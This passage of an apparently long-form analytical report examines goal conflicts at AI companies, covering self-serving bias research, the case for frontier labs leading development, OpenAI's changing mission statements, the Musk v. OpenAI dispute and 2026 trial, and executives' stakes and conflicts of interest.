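Many of the people in these cases probably believed they were serving the original goal. Psychologists have studied how this happens under the name of self-serving bias. In one experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, participants decided what would be fair pay for ten hours' work when someone else had earned $25 for seven. Those who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined themselves as the other worker said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would have been $35.71 and equal total pay $25. Both rules are defensible, and participants leaned towards the one that favoured them.

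In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested the bias in a negotiation. They put 98 business students into pairs and gave both members the same 27 pages about a traffic accident. One student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other played the defendant. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff would get whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for coming close, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

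Plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 more than defendants, on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked another group to list the weaknesses in their own case first. In that group the gap fell to about $4,700, 4% failed to settle, and average legal costs fell from about $27,000 to $13,500. The sample was small (26 ordinary pairs and 23 that listed weaknesses), but the differences were large.

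The bias seems to come from evaluating information selectively, as Babcock and Loewenstein argue in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In a 1995 version of the experiment, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew beforehand.

Warning people about the bias did not help. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, participants who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. This is discouraging for any company that hopes to manage goal conflicts by talking about them openly. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), for example, Anthropic acknowledged that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development". Writing down the case against a decision might do more than such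 an acknowledgement, as might agreeing on release criteria before anyone knows which model they will hold back.

No one has run Babcock and colleagues' experiment on AI executives. Experience does not reliably remove the bias, since the researchers cite signs of it in veteran negotiators and trial lawyers. Executives also get less correction than plaintiffs, because no judge rules on whether a model was safe enough to sell.

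### "We must lead in order to make the technology safe"

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a careful company has to be at or near the front of AI development. OpenAI's Charter states that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic argues in more detail that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods can work only on large models, so researchers limited to weaker models could not study either.

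The argument assumes that other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this company does, and that this company would handle it more safely than whoever took its place. It also assumes that being at the front allows safety research, or influence over rivals, that would be impossible from further back, and that these gains outweigh the harm of adding another fast competitor. Finally, it assumes that the company will use its lead for safety when doing so becomes expensive. If all of this holds, even someone who fears AI should want the company to lead.

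Some of the premises people use to justify leading the field better support staying near the front. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a responsible company to compete for staff and customers. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and notes that a company's example still influences others when it isn't the leader, though less powerfully. Anthropic also argues that its research needs access to very capable models, which a company in close second place would have.

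Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays out of the race. Joining reduces the risk by 3 percentage points through the company's research and example, but also raises it by making everyone hurry. Joining is right if the hurry adds less than 3 points. The company's leaders might estimate that it adds 1 point and a critic that it adds 4, and no experiment can show who is correct. Self-interest can bias this kind of estimate without anyone noticing. The problem grows if several companies each believe that they are the careful one. The harm from hurrying may then add up while the benefits overlap, because different companies' safeguards are often similar.

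Critics dispute different premises. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown long enough to make AI safe would outlast America's lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments seek an international deal, and to resume only if that fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Anthropic has answered calls for it to stop alone by saying that this "would change who the front-runner is" and little else, according to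 a news report that Downes (2026) quotes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Ambition and conviction can lead to the same action, so perhaps the most useful question is which actions a leader's stated reasons would rule out. OpenAI bought "huge amounts of compute" when its revenue was relatively small, which Altman explains by a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder observed that his principles double as a rationale for the company's business moves. He may well hold the belief, but a company that only wanted to grow would have made the same purchases.

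OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI does restrict the company, and the Charter gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI judges whether the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and few companies think of their rivals that way. Altman's 2026 principles don't mention the promise, as Euronews (2026) noticed, but omitting it from a new essay doesn't repeal it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general also require the company to adopt the Charter. Euronews therefore went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

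Anthropic's version also has a limit. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic set itself the stricter standard of assuming that safety might be unachievable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The condition for stopping is therefore real but hard to recognise, and the people who would have to recognise it have the most to lose from stopping.

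There is some evidence of restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Under the argument, Anthropic had to give up something valuable, being first, but only until rivals had moved. Amodei says Anthropic has since given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, at many points for the sake of the mission.

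Amodei's recent call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that developers limit the pace together, and argued that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The company in the lead loses least from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. But a sincere leader would propose the same thing if stopping alone were useless. Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access like that of employees is a better test of sincerity, because its rivals had not agreed to match it.

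### OpenAI's mission in its tax forms

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to share plans openly |
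| 2018 | Drops the passage about openness and working within a larger community |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last change drew the most attention. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but it was only in those for 2022 and 2023. Still, every version from 2016 to 2023 mentioned safe AI somewhere, and the 2024 version doesn't. Alnoor Ebrahim, the management professor who spotted the change, noted in an article for The Fletcher School that it coincided with OpenAI's turn towards profit. The signing dates are consistent with this. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From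 Income Tax* for 2023, with the long wording, in November 2024, and the return for 2024 on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the company completed its restructuring.

The new sentence is almost word for word the one in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI may simply have been making its documents match. Its return for 2024 also still refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity" in the account of the year's work, which someone trying to erase the idea would presumably have removed. The wording alone can't settle the question, though an internal email explaining the edit could.

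The forms are also a poor guide to timing. OpenAI kept describing itself as unconstrained by financial return for years after it created a for-profit arm and took investors' money in 2019. The 2021 edit attracted far less notice than the loss of "safely", but it is closer to what Merton described, because OpenAI's goal changed from helping others reach a result to building it itself. That edit also came late, since the Charter had already said in 2018 that OpenAI would try to build AGI directly, though it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

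### Signs of a goal conflict

Outsiders can see at least part of each sign in the table below. Each sign has an innocent explanation, which is often right, and the last column lists evidence that would help to show whether it is right in a particular case.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The mission statement gets shorter or vaguer | Someone is making documents consistent | Whether the binding version changed too, and what the drafters wrote to each other |
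| A new statement of principles omits an old promise | The new statement is only a summary | Whether the company confirms the promise when asked and has prepared to keep it |
| Leaders cite the mission for every profitable decision | The profitable decision was also the right one | Conditions for stopping that the company published in advance, and cases where it gave up something valuable |
| The company rewrites a safety rule just as the rule begins to bind | The old rule was written before anyone knew the facts | Whether the new rule would have blocked any past decision, and whether people with no stake approved it |
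| The safety committee meets no resistance, as Not For Private Gain reports of OpenAI's | Management agrees with the committee | The dates, reasons and cost of the delays it requested |
| The mission body has no staff of its own for oversight | It is new and still hiring | Its budget over time, and how soon it learns of serious incidents |
| A major customer, supplier or investor gains a say in decisions | The company needs that person's expertise | Which decisions changed afterwards, and whether the person stayed out of those affecting their own firm |
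| The front-runner asks for limits on the whole industry | Stopping alone would achieve little | Whether it backs limits that would cost it more than its rivals, and what it does before they agree |
| The organisation takes up a new purpose when the old one is finished or fails | Its skills are useful elsewhere | Whether people who don't work there would also choose to keep it going |

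## Money and control in OpenAI's founding dispute

Outsiders can seldom read leaders' private messages about why they are changing a company. They can read some of OpenAI's because Elon Musk sued the company and two of his fellow founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk's lawyers obtained emails, texts, meeting notes and pages of Brockman's private journal, and OpenAI published other documents in its defence. The records cover 2015 to 2018, when the founders decided that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money and fought over who would own and run a for-profit company, before Musk left.

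### A nonprofit with startup pay

Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed the idea to Musk on May 25, 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record. Altman thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The plan therefore combined a public purpose with private rewards from the start.

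By November Altman was proposing a Delaware nonprofit, with himself, Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk objected that paying people a nonprofit salary as well as Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The founders still announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December. Musk pledged $1 billion and eventually gave about $38 million.

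### The need for more money

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI models, within a month or two. In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could plausibly cover that, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially afterward. He thought it would ultimately be possible to build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

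Musk and the others agreed that this might require a different kind of organisation. On July 13 Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever thought so too. A week later Brockman suggested that OpenAI become a for-profit in 2018 and a government project later. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

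This agreement matters for judging motives because the founders had a reason other than getting rich to want a for-profit company, and Musk accepted it. That reason didn't settle how to divide the shares or who should be in charge.

### Musk's terms

According to OpenAI, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive. Zilis wrote to Brockman on September 4 that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. Local News Matters, which covered Brockman's testimony, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed a split that gave Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%.

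The argument about control was mainly about how long Musk would keep it. On the night of September 12 he proposed a board on which the first investors, of whom he would be by far the largest, could appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three more seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 members, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes.

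But Musk also wanted each new director to have the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, two objections would keep a newcomer out. Musk's four appointees could therefore have stopped the board from growing and kept him in control for as long as he liked. The other three directors could also have blocked newcomers, but that would have left his majority in place. Whatever Musk intended, control would have passed to a wider group, as he promised, only if he consented.

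Altman testified that Musk refused to put such a promise in a contract. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalled that when the founders asked who would take over if Musk died, Musk answered that "maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI also says Musk told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Both accounts come from parties Musk was suing. Musk testified that his share should have reflected his position as OpenAI's biggest financial backer.

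The negotiations were serious enough that on September 15 Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to become the new company.

### The email of September 20

Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had signed, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with sole control of AGI. He had said he didn't want that, but they wrote that during the negotiation he had "shown to us that absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, they said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They reminded him of his fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could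 do the same.

They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. He wanted to be chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they credited Altman with standing his ground on control when the two of them had not.

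Brockman and Sutskever then admitted that they hadn't challenged Musk over control earlier because they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions. They had assumed that their shares were good enough and hadn't worried about the rest.

The email shows that two people who knew Musk and Altman well suspected both men of wanting something besides the mission, but it does not show that those suspicions were correct. The writers were in the middle of a negotiation and had an interest in its outcome, although they offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk. Altman did not answer their questions in his reply in the thread, saying only that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. At trial nearly nine years later, he described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to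 Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

Musk answered within ten minutes. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and told them to leave and start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. This reply supports his later claim that he gave money to a nonprofit and expected it to remain one, but he sent it just after his colleagues had objected to his control of a for-profit he had helped plan.

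### Brockman's journal

In August 2017, before that email, Brockman was weighing up the nonprofit and for-profit routes when he wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He explained at trial that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The entry fits what he and Sutskever confessed to a month later, so there is little doubt that he wanted to be rich. An 11% stake would have been worth a billion dollars once the company reached a value of about $9 billion, if nobody else's investment had diluted his share.

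The most disputed pages date from November 6. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints long extracts from them beside the lines Musk's lawyers had quoted. By OpenAI's account, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever in early October to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising to stay for a time and agreeing not to recruit its staff if they left. They were still undecided when Brockman, after a breakfast with Sutskever, wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", the founders' term for a public benefit corporation.

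He then debated with himself what they could honestly tell Musk. He reasoned that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He foresaw "a very nasty fight" over any change to a for-profit, in which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning to convert it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

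Musk's lawyers treated these lines as an admission that Brockman knew he and Altman were misleading their main donor and that their plan was wrong. OpenAI replies that Brockman considered accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them, decided that this would be deceitful, and never accepted them. It cites another line in the same entry, where Brockman recorded Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". They left Musk on the board and tried to raise money for the nonprofit.

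OpenAI's explanation fits the passage about lying, where Brockman refuses to make a promise he might not keep, but it fits the passage about the fight less well, because he thought Musk's complaint would be correct. The remark about stealing the nonprofit is harder to apply to later events, because OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk only after he had left, and it kept the nonprofit in charge of that arm.

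Both sides quoted selectively. In the same filing, Musk's lawyers cited his wish, on a September 2017 call, for OpenAI to remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor". The full notes of that call show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company of that kind while keeping the nonprofit alive "in some form". OpenAI's 2024 summary of Musk's plan for the board mentions his initial control but omits his remark that this would change quickly, although the full email appears further down the page.

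### Tesla and Musk's departure

OpenAI says that Musk next tried to bring it into Tesla, his car company, with a budget that would start at $1 billion and grow fast. Brockman's November notes confirm that the founders were discussing the idea. He wrote that they would rather have the b-corp but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. A merger would have solved the money problem, but it would also have put OpenAI inside a company that Musk ran. Brockman and Sutskever had already warned him in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission.

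On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, with more donations and a stronger board, or a major expansion of AI work at Tesla. Brockman replied that evening that he wanted OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its duty should be to humanity. He also reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise funds. A reader of the email could have foreseen a for-profit, although Brockman sounded more attached to the nonprofit than he had in his journal.

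Musk left in February. According to OpenAI, he told the staff he would pursue AI at Tesla because no other organisation could raise enough money. That December he told his former colleagues that OpenAI "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that was controlled by the nonprofit and limited how much investors could earn. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance, and he asked only for it to state that he had no financial interest in the new company. It also says he declined several offers of shares.

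How urgently OpenAI needed billions in 2017 is less clear than either side later suggested. In a November 2017 draft of what to tell Musk, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and added that more money wouldn't speed up the work for the moment. That amount was still about four times what Musk gave in total, and the founders already expected to need $10 billion eventually. Still, the draft suggests they had some time to look for an arrangement that kept the nonprofit's share larger, though nobody can know whether investors would have accepted one.

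### The 2026 trial

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then he was running xAI, a direct competitor. His complaint grew to 26 claims by November 2024, but Fortune (2026) reported that only two were left when the trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims a few days earlier.

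Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient has to use it for that purpose. He had to show that his dealings with them created such a trust and that they broke it by restructuring OpenAI. His other claim against them was unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained money they had no right to keep. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of helping them breach the trust. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the restructuring, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity.

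Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had decided in January that the case should go to trial. She found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk claimed he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given the money without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever.

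Musk told the jurors that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on Brockman's wealth. Brockman agreed that he had invested no money in OpenAI for his stake, now worth close to $30 billion. When Molo asked, he also conceded that he had not given back the $29 billion beyond what he had once hoped for. Musk's lawyers accepted that OpenAI still had a nonprofit, but argued that the for-profit company now effectively controlled it (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

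Brockman answered that the nonprofit held a stake worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. Both men presented Musk as someone who had wanted OpenAI for himself and was now trying to damage a rival, and Altman called him jealous.

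The value of the nonprofit's stake is good evidence that the charity did not end up with nothing. It is weaker evidence of why the founders acted as they did, because Brockman's shares and the nonprofit's stake gained value together. The charity's wealth also does not settle whether OpenAI has kept to its mission, because that mission is not to accumulate money for good causes.

Molo's point about Brockman's $30 billion gain has a similar weakness, because Brockman could not have known in 2017 that he would gain anything like that much. Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified that the huge rewards for building AGI first might make safety "a secondary consideration". On cross-examination he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build AGI.

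### The verdict

The nine jurors were advisory, so they gave their view of the facts and the judge made the decision. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

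Musk had three years to sue. Such a period usually starts when people learn, or should have learned, of the harm done to them. Musk filed in August 2024, so his suit would usually be too late if he knew or should have known of the harm before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the for-profit plans for years and sued only when OpenAI became a serious competitor to xAI. Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to the theft of the charity.

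The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission. On the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, jurors had to settle the question of timing first, and they never reached the allegations. Musk was therefore right that he had lost on what he called "a calendar technicality", but wrong to say that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. No court has ruled either way on that claim.

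Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge warned that this would be difficult, since the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The use of an advisory jury may also complicate the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal would have to address the judge's own finding (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

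Other parts of the lawsuit were still open that summer, which can delay an appeal because the losing side normally has to wait for a final judgment. On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims, which concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, and for everything else still awaiting final judgment. On July 10 Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that might get the antitrust claims heard, but noted the judge's scepticism. No appeals court had ruled on the charity claims by then.

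### What private documents can prove about motive

Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial, like many others, came down to whom the jurors would believe. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document". Brockman had written that he wanted a billion dollars, but the entry doesn't show that he would have chosen differently without that wish. He also had another reason, shared by Musk, for wanting a for-profit company.

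Musk's motives are also open to more than one reading. His emails show that he wanted control, at least at first. He might have wanted it because he liked being in charge or because he distrusted everyone else with AGI, and he could easily have had both reasons. OpenAI sees his refusal to keep funding it after he failed to get control as ambition, while Musk sees it as a refusal to let others use a charity's money to launch a startup.

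The September 2017 email comes closest to identifying a cause, because in it Brockman and Sutskever said that the thought of their shares had kept them from challenging Musk. But people often misjudge their own reasons, and the two were apologising to colleagues they hoped to keep. They may also have found it easier to confess to greed than to admit that Musk intimidated them, although they wrote elsewhere in the email that they had been afraid to speak up.

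Their offer to give up their shares would be stronger evidence, since it meant choosing the mission over money, but Musk ended the talks before they had to give anything up. Their refusal to let him control AGI is no clearer, because it protected both the mission as they understood it and their own influence over the company.

The public knows much more about Brockman's wish to be rich than about what Altman or Musk wanted for themselves, because Brockman kept a journal that Musk's lawyers obtained and that became an exhibit. No comparable diary from Altman or Musk emerged at the trial.

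## Leaders' shares, outside investments and the rules on conflicts of interest

Outsiders can learn more about leaders' holdings than about their ambitions, because courts and securities regulators can make people disclose what they own. Some leaders own shares in the AI company they run, and some own part of a business that sells to it or buys from it. A leader may also hold shares in a young company whose value jumps when the AI company signs a deal with it, even if the first payment is years away.

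### Brockman's stake in OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds a stake in the company worth close to $30 billion, which Musk's lawyer questioned him about. *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Jin and Clark (2026), puts OpenAI's value at around $850 billion, which would make Brockman's stake about 3.5% of the company. If OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, he would lose about $3 billion on paper.

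Brockman has outside interests too. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about several deals between OpenAI and businesses in which he holds an interest, and accused him of a conflict, according to Local News Matters. Brockman defended OpenAI's commitment to its mission and pointed to the nonprofit's work on public health and "AI resilience". He also holds stakes in two startups that Sam Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter to Altman that cited Reuters. These ties could matter when Altman steps aside from a deal, because a colleague who takes his place might profit from it too. It is unknown whether Brockman has ever taken Altman's place on such a deal.

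### Anthropic's founders and their pledge

Anthropic's seven founders own nearly equal stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports from the company's filing for its initial public offering that Dario Amodei had 240.6 million shares on September 30 and the other six had between 231.8 million and 244.2 million each. These counts include some stock options, which cost money to exercise, so they slightly overstate the founders' wealth. All seven planned to sell some shares in the offering. Investors bought 980 million shares, about 956 million of them from the company itself, so the founders can have sold at most about 24 million of their 1.69 billion.

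Each founder has pledged to give 80% of this stock to philanthropy. At the offer price of $83, a typical stake works out as follows:

- Total: 240 million × $83 = $19.9 billion
- Pledged: 80% of $19.9 billion = $15.9 billion
- Kept: 20% of $19.9 billion = $4.0 billion

The shares pledged by all seven founders are worth about $112 billion in total. The pledge is public but not legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open.

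Amodei explained the pledge in January 2026 by arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). He has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, into donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give up ownership of what they contribute and then recommend grants to charities, and no law requires the funds to pay out a minimum each year. The gift is just under 2% of what he had. But a lockup bars the founders from selling most of their stock for up to a year after the offering, so it is too early to judge any of them by how much they have given.

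The pledge covers money but has little effect on voting power. Amodei still votes the shares he gave away, and a founder could give up 98% of a stake and still have a say in the share that carries most of the general votes.

Like leader B in the earlier example, the founders still have a charitable reason to care about the stock price, and so do many of their staff. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and about half of its staff have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they donate, up to three for one. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the staff's gifts and the matching shares were worth about $156 billion when the stock traded at around $95. Four days later, Canelakes repeated the calculation at $87.64 a share and got $144 billion. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%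 above a set baseline.

### Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman owns no OpenAI stock directly, and OpenAI paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) reported his explanation that he didn't want the seductions of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. But he had invested in hundreds of startups, some of which later did business with OpenAI.

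Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of nine such companies in May 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) gives the value of Altman's stakes at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing. He also had $3.2 million in the chipmaker Cerebras.

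The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of a leader's conflict of interest. OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, but Altman would have gained only about $29 million even if the deal had multiplied the value of his stake by ten. OpenAI has never bought any power from Helion, yet Altman's stake in Helion was about 500 times as large as his stake in Cerebras.

Jin and Clark reported in April 2026 that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, which was running short of cash. OpenAI would have invested roughly $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times Helion's earlier valuation of $5.4 billion. If Altman's stake had grown in proportion, it would have been worth about $10.7 billion, a gain of about $9 billion. He would have had to sell shares to spend any of that gain, and Helion has no revenue.

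OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of the Journal's article. But it did acquire rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used the deal to attract other investors. In June, Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor, invested in Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which raised the value of Altman's stake to about $4.1 billion. Those figures come from 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article whose title describes OpenAI as Altman's private cash machine, so they warrant some caution. Even if they are accurate, OpenAI's deal may not have caused the increase, since Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from Helion, starting in 2028.

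Altman's position could help his investments even without a deal between them and OpenAI. While SoftBank was negotiating to put $40 billion into OpenAI, he asked it to join a funding round for Helion, according to Jin and Clark. SoftBank had an obvious reason to keep him happy, although it may simply have liked the investment. Altman also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office holds shares. He has used his startup shares as collateral for a line of credit and invests the borrowed money in more companies. If those shares fell in value, he could therefore come under financial pressure sooner than an investor without debts.

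An investment by Altman does not guarantee a deal with OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy Rain AI, a chip startup he had backed, but the purchase fell through and OpenAI acquired only some patents (Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*).

The Information also obtained OpenAI's confidential IPO filing, which describes its dealings with "related parties", the accountants' term for investors, directors and others whose ties to a company might affect the terms they get. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* explains that about 72% of what OpenAI spends on delivering its products goes to related parties such as Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a major shareholder. These payments are mostly a separate matter from Altman's private holdings, though the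 Chinese article doesn't distinguish between them. The percentage raises questions about Microsoft's influence but doesn't measure what Altman gains.

### The official inquiries and the replies

On May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing and for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. It wanted to know whether charitable donations were raising the value of companies in which executives hold shares. Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026).

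Neither letter is a finding of wrongdoing. Both rely on the Journal's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. The committee's chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's government work the year before, and Musk was in court against OpenAI that week. These circumstances don't make the letters' questions less reasonable.

OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, and GeekWire quotes a Helion spokesperson as saying he did so to let the companies explore further partnerships. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the court that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his interests.

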